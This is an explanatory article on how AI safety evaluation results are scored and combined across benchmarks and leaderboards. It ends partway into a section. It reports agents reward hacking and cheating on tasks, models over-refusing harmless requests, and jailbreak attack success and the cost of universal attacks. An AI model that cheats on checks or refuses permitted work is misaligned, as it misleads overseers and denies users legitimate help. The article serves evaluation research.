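# Combining AI safety evaluation results across models and tasks

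## Safety scores and how leaderboards combine them

A safety evaluation tests how an artificial intelligence model behaves when harm is possible, such as when a user asks for help with a crime or when a model working through a long task by itself has a chance to cheat. Developers, universities and independent testing firms run these evaluations on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and publish the results on leaderboards, which are public tables that compare models. A model usually takes many tests, so most leaderboards reduce its results to a combined score, which is a single number or rank. The arithmetic is simple, but it can determine which model comes first.

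### What a safety evaluation produces

*Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a guide by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, which is separate from what the model is able to do. This covers whether a response makes harm more or less likely and how severe the harm would be. The guide includes requests with harmful intent and innocent ones that carry a high risk of accident, such as a question about the right dose of a drug. It also explains that when a company calls a new model safer than the last one, the company means that the new model scored better on a set of tests that somebody built.

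The smallest unit of a safety test is the item, a single prompt, question or scenario that the evaluator gives to the model. A benchmark is a fixed set of items with a rule for scoring the responses. One benchmark usually covers one task, meaning a kind of situation where safety matters, such as responding to harmful requests or working as an agent, which involves taking actions on a computer step by step with little supervision. Benchmarks vary widely in size. *HELM Safety*, a Stanford University leaderboard by Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, includes both SimpleSafetyTests, which has 100 plainly dangerous prompts, and BBQ, which has 58,492 multiple-choice questions on social bias.

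A judge, which can be a person, a program or another AI model, then decides whether each response was acceptable. For multiple-choice questions, a program can compare letters. Free-text responses have to be read, and because there are tens of thousands of them, too many for people to read, most leaderboards use a model. But a model may leave some responses ungraded. Kaiyom and colleagues asked several models to grade the responses that one weak model, DBRX-Instruct, had given to HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. GPT-4o graded all of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded only 72.8%, mostly because it refused to handle the material, and in general it refused more often when the responses were more harmful. Dropping the ungraded responses would therefore make the worst models look better than they are.

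Agent work is even harder to judge. An agent may engage in reward hacking, satisfying the checks on a task while violating its intent, and both human inspectors and model judges can be unreliable at spotting this. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) therefore plants known, detectable loopholes in its tasks and has a program record whether the agent used one. This method is more reliable, but the program counts only the planted loopholes, and an agent may find others.

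The usual measure for harmful requests is the attack success rate, the share of harmful goals for which the judge counted an attack as successful. An attack is an attempt to elicit unsafe behaviour, using either the plain request or a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a developer's safeguards. The rate therefore depends on both the model and the attack. When Kaiyom and colleagues reran HarmBench with prompts that an automated method had altered, the scores of nine models fell by 25.9% on average, and some models changed rank. Claude 3 Haiku scored higher than GPT-4o mini on the plain prompts (0.913 to 0.849, where 1 is the safest possible score) but lower on the altered ones (0.625 to 0.765).

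An attack success rate also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by a security company, gives the chance that an attacker breaks a model's safeguards in one attempt. For requests about chemical weapons, that chance is 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts succeed independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which gives about 58% for fifteen attempts. This is only a rough guide, because some requests are much easier to push through than others, so real attempts are not independent. An evaluator can report either number as "the attack success rate", so readers need to know the number of attempts before comparing rates.

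A model can achieve a perfect attack success rate of zero by refusing every request, so evaluators also test for over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request because it looks harmful. XSTest, another benchmark in HELM Safety, does this with a mix of 450 safe and unsafe prompts. One safe prompt asks how to "kill" a Docker process, the usual programmers' term for stopping a program, and a model that refuses because of that word fails the item.

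### A worked example

The results of a safety evaluation form a table with models as rows and tests as columns. The table below is an invented example. Every entry is the percentage of acceptable behaviour, so higher is better, and an attack success rate of 2% appears as 98. The second test of harmful requests is a near copy of the first.

| Model | Harmful requests 1 | Harmful requests 2 | Harmless requests answered | Agent runs without misconduct |
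|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98 | 96 | 60 | 90 |
| B | 90 | 88 | 85 | 92 |
| C | 80 | 78 | 95 | 99 |

Model A almost never helps with harmful requests, but it also refuses 40% of harmless ones. Model C is too compliant in conversation but behaves almost perfectly as an agent. Model B does reasonably well in every area but isn't the best in any.

Which model ranks as safest depends on how the four scores are combined. An evaluator with no reason to favor any test would average all four, which puts B first with 88.75, ahead of C with 88.0 and A with 86.0. But the first two columns could be seen as testing the same thing, which the plain average would then count twice. Merging them into one test and averaging the resulting three scores puts C first with 91.0, followed by B with 88.7 and A with 82.3. Another evaluator might argue that refusing a harmless request endangers no one and belongs in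 a review of usefulness. Dropping that column from the original four puts A first with 94.7, followed by B with 90.0 and C with 85.7.

| Model | All four tests | Near copies as one test | Without harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 86.0 | 82.3 | **94.7** |
| B | **88.75** | 88.7 | 90.0 |
| C | 88.0 | **91.0** | 85.7 |

All three evaluators computed a weighted average, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄, where the x's are a model's four results and the weights w add up to 1. The first evaluator gave each test a weight of one quarter. Merging the near copies gives weights of one sixth, one sixth, one third and one third. Dropping the harmless requests gives that test a weight of zero and the other three a third each. An evaluator who takes a plain average is also using weights, and how much each kind of test counts was set by whoever decided how many tests of that kind to include.

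The three results are also not equally reliable. If each test had 200 independent items, the difference between B's and C's plain averages would have a standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation) of about 1.6 points. B leads C by only 0.75 points, so a second run with new items could easily reverse their order. A's lead of 4.7 points in the last column is about three times its standard error and would probably survive a second run, but it depends entirely on the decision to leave a column out, and adding more items can't show whether that decision was right.

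### How real leaderboards compute their figures

Five leaderboards show how much practice varies. HELM Safety, which the Stanford group released in November 2024, is now mainly of historical interest. In December 2024, the industry consortium MLCommons released AILuminate, a grading system for chatbots. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* explains the system to general readers. *Libra-Leaderboard* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2025) combines safety with capability. The two newest leaderboards come from Gray Swan and the nonprofit FAR.AI, which both specialise in attacking models. FAR.AI announced its ranking in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

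| Leaderboard | Headline figure | Weights | Uncertainty shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety, Kaiyom and colleagues | Mean of five benchmark scores | One fifth per benchmark | No error range in the announcement |
| Libra-Leaderboard, Li and colleagues | Closeness to perfect safety and capability | Same formula for both, but the lagging one counts for more | No error range in the main results |
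| AILuminate, MLCommons | Grade for the share of violating responses, relative to a reference | Every response alike | Five broad grades, no error range in the scale |
| AI Security Leaderboard, FAR.AI | Estimated cost of finding a reusable attack | None; a threshold of three quarters of requests | Only a lower bound for two of four models |
| Frontier Hazard Tracker, Gray Swan | One rate per benchmark, no overall score on the front page | In the cheating test, 25 scenarios alike | Confidence intervals |

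HELM Safety applies the plain average from the worked example to real data. Kaiyom and colleagues scaled five benchmark scores from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning less risk, and averaged them for each of 24 models. The score for BBQ, a bias benchmark, was the share of answers that were exactly correct. For the other four benchmarks, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B served as judges. Each scored every response, and the researchers averaged their scores. Both judges were also among the 24 models tested, so each helped grade its own responses.

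Because each benchmark has equal weight, an item in a small benchmark counts for more than an item in a large one. At the sizes Kaiyom and colleagues list, one prompt in SimpleSafetyTests moved the headline score about 585 times as much as one question in BBQ. The risks are also weighted unequally. Violence features in four of the five benchmarks and social discrimination in three, while over-refusal enters only through the safe half of XSTest and so counts for well under a fifth of the score. A model like the hypothetical model A would therefore have lost little for its caution. Kaiyom and colleagues wrote that the evaluation could not designate any model as safe, and that even the best performers were still very likely to behave unsafely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first, but several scores were near the top of the scale, which made the leading models hard to tell apart.

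Li and colleagues began with 57 datasets and 26 models. The datasets cover direct risky prompts, adversarial attacks, conflicts between instructions, and over-sensitivity to harmless prompts. Their results table averages each model's task scores into one safety figure, which ranged from 0.55 to 0.90 in the first release. This average can hide low scores on individual tasks. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the highest average but scored 0.25 on a test of whether users could extract its hidden instructions.

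The unusual part comes after that. Li and colleagues pair the safety score x with a capability score y, both between 0 and 1, and compute

1 − √( ((1 − x)² + (1 − y)²) / 2 ).

The score measures how close a model is to the point (1, 1), where safety and capability are both perfect. Because that point is fixed and doesn't depend on the best score achieved so far, adding a stronger model leaves every other model's score unchanged. Li and colleagues chose the formula because it rewards balance. A model with 0.7 on both counts scores 0.70, while one with 0.9 for safety and 0.5 for capability scores only 0.64, even though their plain averages are the same. They also considered the root mean square, √((x² + y²)/2), which rewards imbalance and gives the lopsided model 0.73 and the balanced one 0.70.

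A safe but weak model could climb a safety ranking based on the Libra formula without becoming any safer, because the formula gives more weight to whichever of safety and capability is lower. For the model at 0.9 for safety and 0.5 for capability, a small gain in capability raises the score five times as much as an equal gain in safety, since its capability is five times as far from a perfect score. Capability had more room to move the ranking regardless of the formula, because capability scores in the first release spread over most of the range from 20 to 90 out of 100.

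The invented models can show the effect, if "harmless requests answered" stands in for capability and the mean of the other three tests for safety. A then scores 71.5, B 87.3 and C 89.3. The plain average of the same two numbers would give A 77.3, so the formula costs A almost six points for its lopsidedness, whereas B and C lose about one point or less. (Li and colleagues themselves count over-sensitivity as part of safety, so this is an illustration of the arithmetic and not of how they would grade A.)

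MLCommons does not publish an average as its headline result for AILuminate. In version 1.0, the version it documents, the system under test receives one prompt at a time and returns one response. According to MLCommons' *Technical Users*, the official run uses 12,000 private prompts per language, and another 12,000 public ones are available for practice. *AILuminate*, the technical account of the benchmark, lists 12 hazard categories for the prompts, ranging from violent crime and indiscriminate weapons to defamation, privacy and unqualified specialist advice. A panel of evaluator models decides whether each response violates a written standard.

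MLCommons grades a system by comparing its percentage of violating responses with that of a reference. It builds the reference from the two best-performing open-weight models, meaning models anyone can download, with fewer than 15 billion parameters. A system with more than three times the reference rate gets "Poor", and one with more than 1.5 times the rate gets "Fair". "Good" covers rates from half the reference to 1.5 times the reference, and "Very Good" and "Excellent" are for lower rates. MLCommons gives a grade for each hazard and one overall. Because the overall grade is based on the percentage of all responses that are violations, each hazard counts in proportion to its number of prompts, regardless of how severe its violations would be.

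The grades are easy to read, as intended, but they depend on the reference. In the first column of the invented table, A violates on 2% of harmful requests, B on 10% and C on 20%. Against a reference that violates on 8%, B is "Good" and C is "Fair". If a later generation of small models brought the reference down to 5%, B would drop to "Fair" and C to "Poor", although neither had changed its behaviour. AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024) reports that MLCommons acknowledged at the launch that the grades are relative and not an absolute measure of safety. MLCommons also warned of significant uncertainty because a model can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. Broad grades hide small fluctuations of this kind unless a system is near a boundary, where a fluctuation can raise or lower it by a whole grade. The violation rate does not include over-refusal. MLCommons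 also leaves out hazards that only emerge over a longer exchange, so the grade does not cover agent misconduct, the last column of the invented table.

FAR.AI ranks models mainly by the estimated cost of finding one universal attack, instead of by a percentage. An attack is universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as biology or cyber attacks. To estimate the cost, FAR.AI's researchers broke known jailbreaks into building blocks, wrote a program that recombines them, and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models under identical conditions. The estimate assumes that the attacker has the same toolkit.

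For Grok 4.5, that cost was $58 for an attack that worked in every domain FAR.AI tested, and $24 in the cyber domain alone. Breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. FAR.AI found no universal attack against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one in this way would cost more than $14,000. The leaderboard therefore separates the two strong models from the two weak ones by a wide margin, but it cannot rank the strong pair because it has only a lower bound for them.

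For questions about attackers, a price is more useful than an average because an attacker needs only one method that works, however many others fail. But the price counts only attacks above a success threshold. An attack that succeeds on 76% of requests counts in full and one that succeeds on 74% doesn't count at all, so a very slight improvement could make a model look much more expensive to break. Harmless requests don't affect the price, so a model that refused everything would top the ranking. The dollar figures also assume a low-effort attacker, and FAR.AI found that real expertise multiplied the number of universal attacks by about ten for some models. The announcement gives no error ranges for these estimates.

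Gray Swan goes furthest in keeping scores separate. As of early December 2026, the front page of its tracker lists individual results for 17 benchmarks and no overall score. The units differ between benchmarks. For chemical and biological misuse, the figure is the chance of a break within one attempt. For reward hacking, it is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios with equal weight. Three models that were new in November 2026 had the following results, where lower is better.

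| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The choice of average would not matter here, because Astra has the lowest figure in every column and Neon the highest, so any set of positive weights ranks the three in the same order. In the invented table and the rest of Gray Swan's results, the ranking does depend on the weights. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the order reverses on indirect prompt injection, an attack in which somebody hides instructions in material that an agent will read. Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest on that test, though they trailed OpenAI and Anthropic on cheating.

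Faisal also indicates how precise the figures are. Gray Swan repeats each variant of a scenario five times and publishes confidence intervals, which indicate how far chance could have moved a result. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. That interval nearly spans the gap between Astra's 0.8% and Neon's 8.0%, so a mid-ranked model's exact place is uncertain even within a single test. The differences at the high end are too large for chance to explain, with Gemini 3.8 Flash cheating in 62.8% of runs.

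The tracker doesn't provide a single ranking, so anyone who wants one has to construct it from incomplete results. In early December, Gray Swan had 16 results for GPT-6.2 Astra and only eight for Gemini 4 Neon. Averaging the available results for each model would compare the two on different sets of tests.

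## Deciding what the combined score should measure

The three evaluators in the worked example reached different rankings because each wanted the score to measure something different, and none of them wrote down what they wanted it to measure. Statisticians call the quantity that a reported number should estimate the estimand. For a safety test, the estimand might be the share of harmful requests that a model would help with if each user asked once, or the share of an agent's working sessions that would involve misconduct. A combined score also needs an estimand, and averaging the test results doesn't define one.

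### When two rates are comparable

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) uses a clinical trial to explain what a comparison of attack success rates requires. After three years, 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive, compared with 40% on the standard one. These figures describe what happened in the trial. A doctor who expects the same results for future patients is making an inference, which depends on how well the trial's patients represent them. Calling the new treatment better also involves a value judgement, because survival rates leave out side effects and cost. Readers of a leaderboard take the same steps when they infer future behaviour from recorded responses and then call one model "safer".

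Now suppose the researchers had reported two-year survival for the new treatment and three-year survival for the standard one. More patients survive two years than three on any treatment, so the comparison would favour the new one even if it did nothing. A larger trial wouldn't fix this. Chouldechova and colleagues call the missing condition conceptual coherence, meaning that it makes sense to compare the two estimands. They also require measurement validity, meaning that the numbers measure those estimands. Confidence intervals guarantee neither condition, because they only deal with chance.

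In this framework, the estimand behind an attack success rate has four parts, which the evaluator has to specify: what counts as success, which harmful goals the test represents, the conditions under which the attacker works, and how several attempts at one goal become a single verdict. A precise measurement can still have nothing to do with safety, as it would if an evaluator defined unsafe behaviour as any response that contains the word "hibiscus".

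The columns of the invented table differ on several of these points. The first two count a refusal as acceptable, the third counts it as a failure, and the fourth covers long agent runs instead of single responses. The plain average of all four estimates the chance of acceptable behaviour when half the work is harmful requests, a quarter is harmless requests and a quarter is agent runs. A real service is unlikely to receive that mix.

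If the estimand is instead the share of acceptable behaviour in actual use, on a service where 1% of requests are harmful, 89% are harmless and 10% start agent runs, model C scores 95.2, B 85.7 and A 63.4. B, which led narrowly under the plain average, now trails C by 9.5 points. The weights follow from the estimand, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose them. This may still be the wrong estimand, because it counts a needless refusal as heavily as an answer that helps somebody build a weapon.

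A similar problem arises when evaluators compare one model's success rates across kinds of harm. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that benchmark designers have no principled way to match difficulty between risk areas, so a model may face easy prompts on adult content and hard ones on hate speech. A higher rate in one area could then reflect the prompts rather than the model. The comparison makes sense if both sets of prompts match what users ask, because each rate then measures how often the model misbehaves in practice when that subject comes up.

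Giving every model the same test doesn't guarantee a valid comparison. If a developer trained its latest model on a benchmark's items, the new model's score no longer measures what the old model's score did. Different tests can also measure the same thing. An evaluator who checks for toxic speech in Canada needs separate prompts in English and French, with one definition of toxic speech for both.

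### One attempt or many

The number of attempts per request is part of what an attack success rate measures. If a model gives a harmful response to a request 1% of the time, the chance of at least one harmful response in 392 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%. Averaging these two rates, or comparing one model's single-attempt rate with another's 392-attempt rate, would be meaningless.

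Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a published comparison by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, who reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own method and 0.31 for an established rival, and concluded that theirs was more effective. With their own method, Huang and colleagues collected 392 responses to each request, had a scoring model pick the most promising one, and counted a success if that response passed the judge. With the rival, they collected a single response. So 0.89 is roughly the share of requests for which at least one of 392 responses succeeds, while 0.31 is the share for which a single response does. Huang's method may well be better, but the comparison can't establish this because the two rates measure different things.

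Chouldechova and colleagues also measured how much repetition achieves alone. Junjie Chu and colleagues had tested 17 methods on Llama 2 7B Chat, a small open model, with about 50 chances per request. The best method scored 0.88, and many of the others stayed below 0.6. Chouldechova's team got 0.83 by repeating the unaltered requests 50 times, though this comparison is rough because the two teams used different judges. The baseline in Chu's study was only 0.31 because it allowed one response per request, so a mediocre method could easily have beaten it.

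The number of attempts can also affect which jailbreak method ranks first. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested two methods, Rewriting and DeepInception, on 50 requests to the open model Vicuna. Rewriting succeeded on 64% of requests with up to 25 responses per request, and DeepInception on 32% with one response. With up to five responses per request for both methods, Rewriting fell to 16% and DeepInception rose to 66%. For the second comparison, the researchers also cut the number of separate searches Rewriting could run, so the response limit may not explain the whole reversal.

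Because requests differ in difficulty, using the formula to convert a one-attempt rate into a many-attempt rate can give a result that is far off. In the first column of the invented table, model A complied with 2% of harmful requests. Suppose the evaluator tried each request once. If every request has a 2% chance of success per attempt, ten attempts will succeed at least once on about 18% of them (1 − 0.98^10), and A's score will fall from 98 to 82. If 2% of the requests always succeed and the rest never do, A's score will stay at 98. The one-attempt rate is the same in both cases, so the evaluator can't use it to determine which one applies.

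Chouldechova and colleagues found this pattern in real data. They ran a model under 49 text-generation settings and collected 49 responses to each request under each setting. The one-attempt success rate stayed near 0.2 under nearly all the settings. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts varied much more, because some settings gave a small chance of success to many requests that had almost never succeeded.

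An unequal number of attempts could reverse the ranking in the worked example. When the evaluator left out the harmless requests, A led B by 94.7 to 90.0. If the evaluator had allowed ten attempts against A but only one against B in the first column, A's average could be as low as 89.2, which would put B ahead. To compare the two fairly, the evaluator would have to rerun the test with the same number of attempts against each or use records of every attempt at every request.

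Evaluators also use "attack success rate" for other quantities. Some count a goal as achieved if any attack from a set works on it. Others report the rate for whichever single attack works best across all goals, which cannot exceed the any-attack rate for the same set. FAR.AI's price for a universal attack belongs with the single-attack rates, so evaluators should not average it with any-attack rates, even after rescaling.

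### How judge errors change a rate

Suppose two evaluators agree on the estimand and use equal attempts. They still depend on a judge that makes mistakes. Let α be the true share of responses that are harmful. The judge flags a harmful response with probability TPR (the true positive rate) and wrongly flags a harmless one with probability FPR (the false positive rate). Correct flags make up TPR × α of all responses and false alarms make up FPR × (1 − α), so

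expected measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

The measured rate is guaranteed to equal the true rate only if the judge is perfect, with a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both behave harmfully exactly half the time, and a judge that classifies about 80% of each system's responses correctly. The measured rates are 0.46 and 0.60 because the judge's error rates differ between the two systems.

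| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Harmful responses that the judge flags (TPR) | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Harmless responses that the judge flags (FPR) | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected measured rate | 0.46 | 0.60 |

System Y looks much less safe only because the judge is quicker to flag its responses. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy, as many papers do, would not reveal the problem. Chouldechova and colleagues list real cases in which error rates seem to depend on the model. In one, two judges often mistook a cautious habit of Claude 2.1 for harmful behaviour but rarely made that mistake with other models.

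False alarms matter most for models that seldom misbehave. If a model's true rate is 2% and the judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05, the measured rate is 6.7%, and nearly three quarters of the flagged responses are harmless. Repeated attempts make this worse, because a single false alarm is enough for a goal to count as achieved. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with an FPR of 0.01 would mark about 39.5% of goals as achieved after 50 attempts at each, even if every response were harmless. They assume the judge's errors are independent, which may not be true in practice.

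An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can work backwards. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating them from a sample with known labels and then inverting the formula:

estimated true rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

The correction gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 for system X and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 for system Y, which both equal 0.5. Labelling responses by hand is expensive, and estimating the error rates on one model and using them for all would reduce that expense, but it can make the comparison less accurate. With X's error rates, Y's corrected score is (0.60 − 0.16) / 0.60, or 0.73, so the false gap between the systems grows from 14 points before the correction to 23 after it.

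Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this shortcut with two small models answering exam questions. On biology questions, one judge's TPR − FPR was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. Because the correction divides by this difference, a small mismatch can become a large error. In one comparison, the shared correction gave an apparently confident result that the better model was worse. The questions tested knowledge, but the same formula applies to safety evaluations. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's quality separately for each model before relying on a shared correction.

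### How much the choice of judge matters

Several studies from 2026 show how much a judge can change a safety result. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) collected responses from six models to the 400 requests in HarmBench. One judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then graded them under 12 versions of its instructions. All 12 used the same definition of harm, but they differed in wording, in whether they gave the judge an expert persona, and in whether the judge assessed a response claim by claim or as a whole.

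| Model | Lowest harmful rate | Highest harmful rate | Largest shift from rewording alone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 20.1 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 14.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 13.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 10.7 |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 3.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 2.1 |

Most of the variation came from wording. Versions of the instructions that called the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist" consistently produced higher harmful rates than versions that called it a "senior AI safety evaluator". The models' rankings varied less than their rates. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, averaged 0.89, and DeepSeek V3 had the highest harmful rate under every version. Models in the middle of the ranking changed places more easily. When Zhang resampled the requests, the order of GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6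 depended on the wording in 84% of the samples. Across versions, the harmful rate varied most for requests about copyright, by 39.6 points, and did not vary for requests about harassment. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment can't establish which version is right.

Judges can also differ because they define success differently. Nguyen and colleagues compared a keyword check, which counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success, with a model that scored how specific and convincing each response was. For one family of attacks, the keyword check reported success in 96.0% of cases and the scoring model in 2.7%. The researchers read 50 of the responses from Vicuna and found that 31 only restated the request in English. The keyword check measures whether the tested model refused, while the scoring model is meant to measure whether it gave usable help. The reversals that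 Nguyen and colleagues found concern attacks and not models, since Vicuna had the highest attack success rate of the three tested models under all three of the study's judges.

Changing the judge can reverse which of two models has the higher success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues cite results in which the success rates were 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% under a ChatGPT judge.

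An evaluator could try to fix this by writing the intended definition of safety into the judge's instructions. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges this way and found that they seldom changed their verdicts when the definition differed from their default standard of safety. The judge may therefore apply a different criterion from the written one, and an evaluator could detect this only by comparing its verdicts with human labels.

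Two studies reported very different accuracy for the classifier that comes with HarmBench. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges with human verdicts on two datasets. The HarmBench classifier agreed with people on 88.3% of responses in the first dataset. The best judge, JADES, agreed with them on 92.3% and 95.2% of responses in the two datasets, with false positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn and colleagues, 2026) tested the HarmBench classifier on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. For plain harmful requests, the classifier judged 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses correctly and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model.

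Much of the difference between the two studies' results comes from their samples. Schwinn and colleagues collected 6,642 human labels, but only for responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This excluded plain refusals, which any judge gets right, and left responses that were either harmful or had already fooled one judge. Mu's first dataset includes refusals. The coin-flip result may therefore not apply to an ordinary benchmark, and Mu's figures may not hold for a heavily attacked model. Even the lowest false positive rate in Mu's study, 3.9% per response, is high for repeated attempts. If the errors were independent, 50 harmless responses would produce at least one false alarm 86% of the time.

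Adding more judges may not help much. Schwinn and colleagues found harmful requests on which their four judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong. HELM Safety averages two judges, which can reduce errors that only one of them makes but not errors they share.

*XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a safety benchmark covering many countries, simulated judge errors 1,000 times by flipping verdicts at random, at rates based on observed disagreement. The model rankings barely changed, with average rank correlations between 0.933 and 0.975. Random errors affect all models in much the same way, so large differences between models remain. The developers note that the simulation can't rule out systematic bias, which is what separates systems X and Y in the table above.

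### The fixed test and the wider population

Even with a perfect judge, a score can describe either benchmark accuracy, which is a model's performance on the exact questions in the benchmark, or generalized accuracy, which is its performance across the broader population of similar questions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) drew this distinction in AI 800-3, published in February 2026, and explains it in *New Report*. Evaluators often report one percentage without specifying which accuracy they mean.

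Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy can have the same estimate but very different uncertainty. Suppose model B always responds to a given prompt in the same way and passes 180 of 200 harmful requests. Its benchmark accuracy is 90% with no uncertainty, because a second run would produce the same 180 passes. For generalized accuracy, the 200 requests are a sample from a larger set of possible requests. The standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or about 2.1 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 86% to 94%. Real models' responses vary from run to run, which adds uncertainty to both figures. Repeated runs can shrink the uncertainty in benchmark accuracy towards zero, but the evaluator needs new questions to reduce the sampling uncertainty in generalized accuracy.

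For the same reason, two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, and NIST found such pairs in its data. B's 0.75-point lead over C in the plain average is another example. If each model always gives the same response to a given item, B is certainly ahead on the items tested. The standard error of 1.6 points applies only to new items. NIST also shows that generalized linear mixed models can estimate generalized accuracy more precisely, though they require extra assumptions.

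Benchmark accuracy is enough for a developer who wants to know whether an update broke something. Most readers of a safety leaderboard care about requests that nobody has written yet, so they need generalized accuracy. Estimating it requires the benchmark items to be a reasonable sample of some larger population of requests. Even high generalized accuracy on typical harmful requests offers limited protection against an attacker who searches for the exceptions.

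### How often benchmarks define their target

Many benchmarks leave that population vague. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 for construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence about what it is meant to measure. Of the papers, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. The reviewers gave "harmlessness" as one example of a contested concept. Only 53.4% of the papers presented evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

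The sampling figures matter for generalized accuracy. Only 17.1% of benchmarks included any items chosen at random from a defined set, and 12.3% relied entirely on data that happened to be available. The standard error in the last example assumes random sampling, which the latter group did not use.

In 61.2% of the benchmarks, the target was a composite of several abilities or behaviours, so a leaderboard that averages such benchmarks is often combining scores that are already composites. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring each part separately, and mention factor analysis as one way to separate what a test should measure from other skills it happens to require.

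The review has limits as a guide to safety testing. Benchmarks for alignment made up only 8.1% of the sample, and none was newer than 2024. Reviewers also agreed only moderately on the 46 papers that two people read, with a score of 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

A benchmark can have a clear definition and still contain items that don't fit it. Chu and colleagues based their set of 160 harmful requests on companies' usage policies. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the set's ten prompts on political activities and judged that, under OpenAI's policy, complying with one would clearly break the rules, seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. Several only asked whether the model was able to do something. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 0.80 in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and took them as a sign of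 weak enforcement, but many of the counted successes may be acceptable answers to harmless requests.

### Questions to answer before combining results

Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that two results can each be well supported and still not support a combined conclusion, because they concern different systems, populations, conditions, outcomes or periods. A shared label can hide these differences. A benchmark of "legal tasks" may test a bare model on supplied texts, while a law firm's "legal tasks" involve a search tool and a lawyer who checks the result, so evidence about the first is not yet evidence about the second. "Safety" is an even broader label, and the columns of a safety leaderboard may have little else in common.

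Taken together, the work of Reynolds, NIST and Chouldechova and colleagues suggests what an evaluator should settle, in writing, before combining anything:

- What decision will the score inform, and what quantity would the person making it want to know?
- What counts as unsafe behaviour in each test, and does a refusal count for or against the model?
- Which real requests or situations do the items represent, and how did the designers choose them?
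- Did every model face the same number of attempts, the same attackers and comparable settings?
- How often does the judge wrongly flag or miss a response, for each model and each kind of attack?
- Does the score describe the fixed items or a wider population?

An evaluator can correct some differences by rerunning a test with the same number of attempts, or by using labelled responses from each model to adjust for a judge's errors. This usually requires records of individual responses, but Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often don't even state clearly how they calculated their rates. If a difference can't be corrected, the results belong in separate columns.

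Much red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, aims only for what Chouldechova and colleagues call an "existence proof", an example showing that a failure is possible. If a tester gets a chatbot to give instructions for making a poison, the developer has a fault to investigate, however many attempts it took and however rare the request is. This kind of testing doesn't need an estimand, because nobody is estimating a rate. An estimand becomes necessary if somebody counts the examples and compares the totals. Ten failures found in one model and three in another may only mean that the testers spent more time on the first.

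## Putting scores on one scale and weighting them

After deciding what the combined score should estimate, an evaluator has to turn the test results into numbers that can be meaningfully added. A leaderboard may contain percentages, ratings from 1 to 5 and prices in dollars, and the same arithmetic isn't valid for all of them.

### What kind of scale a score has

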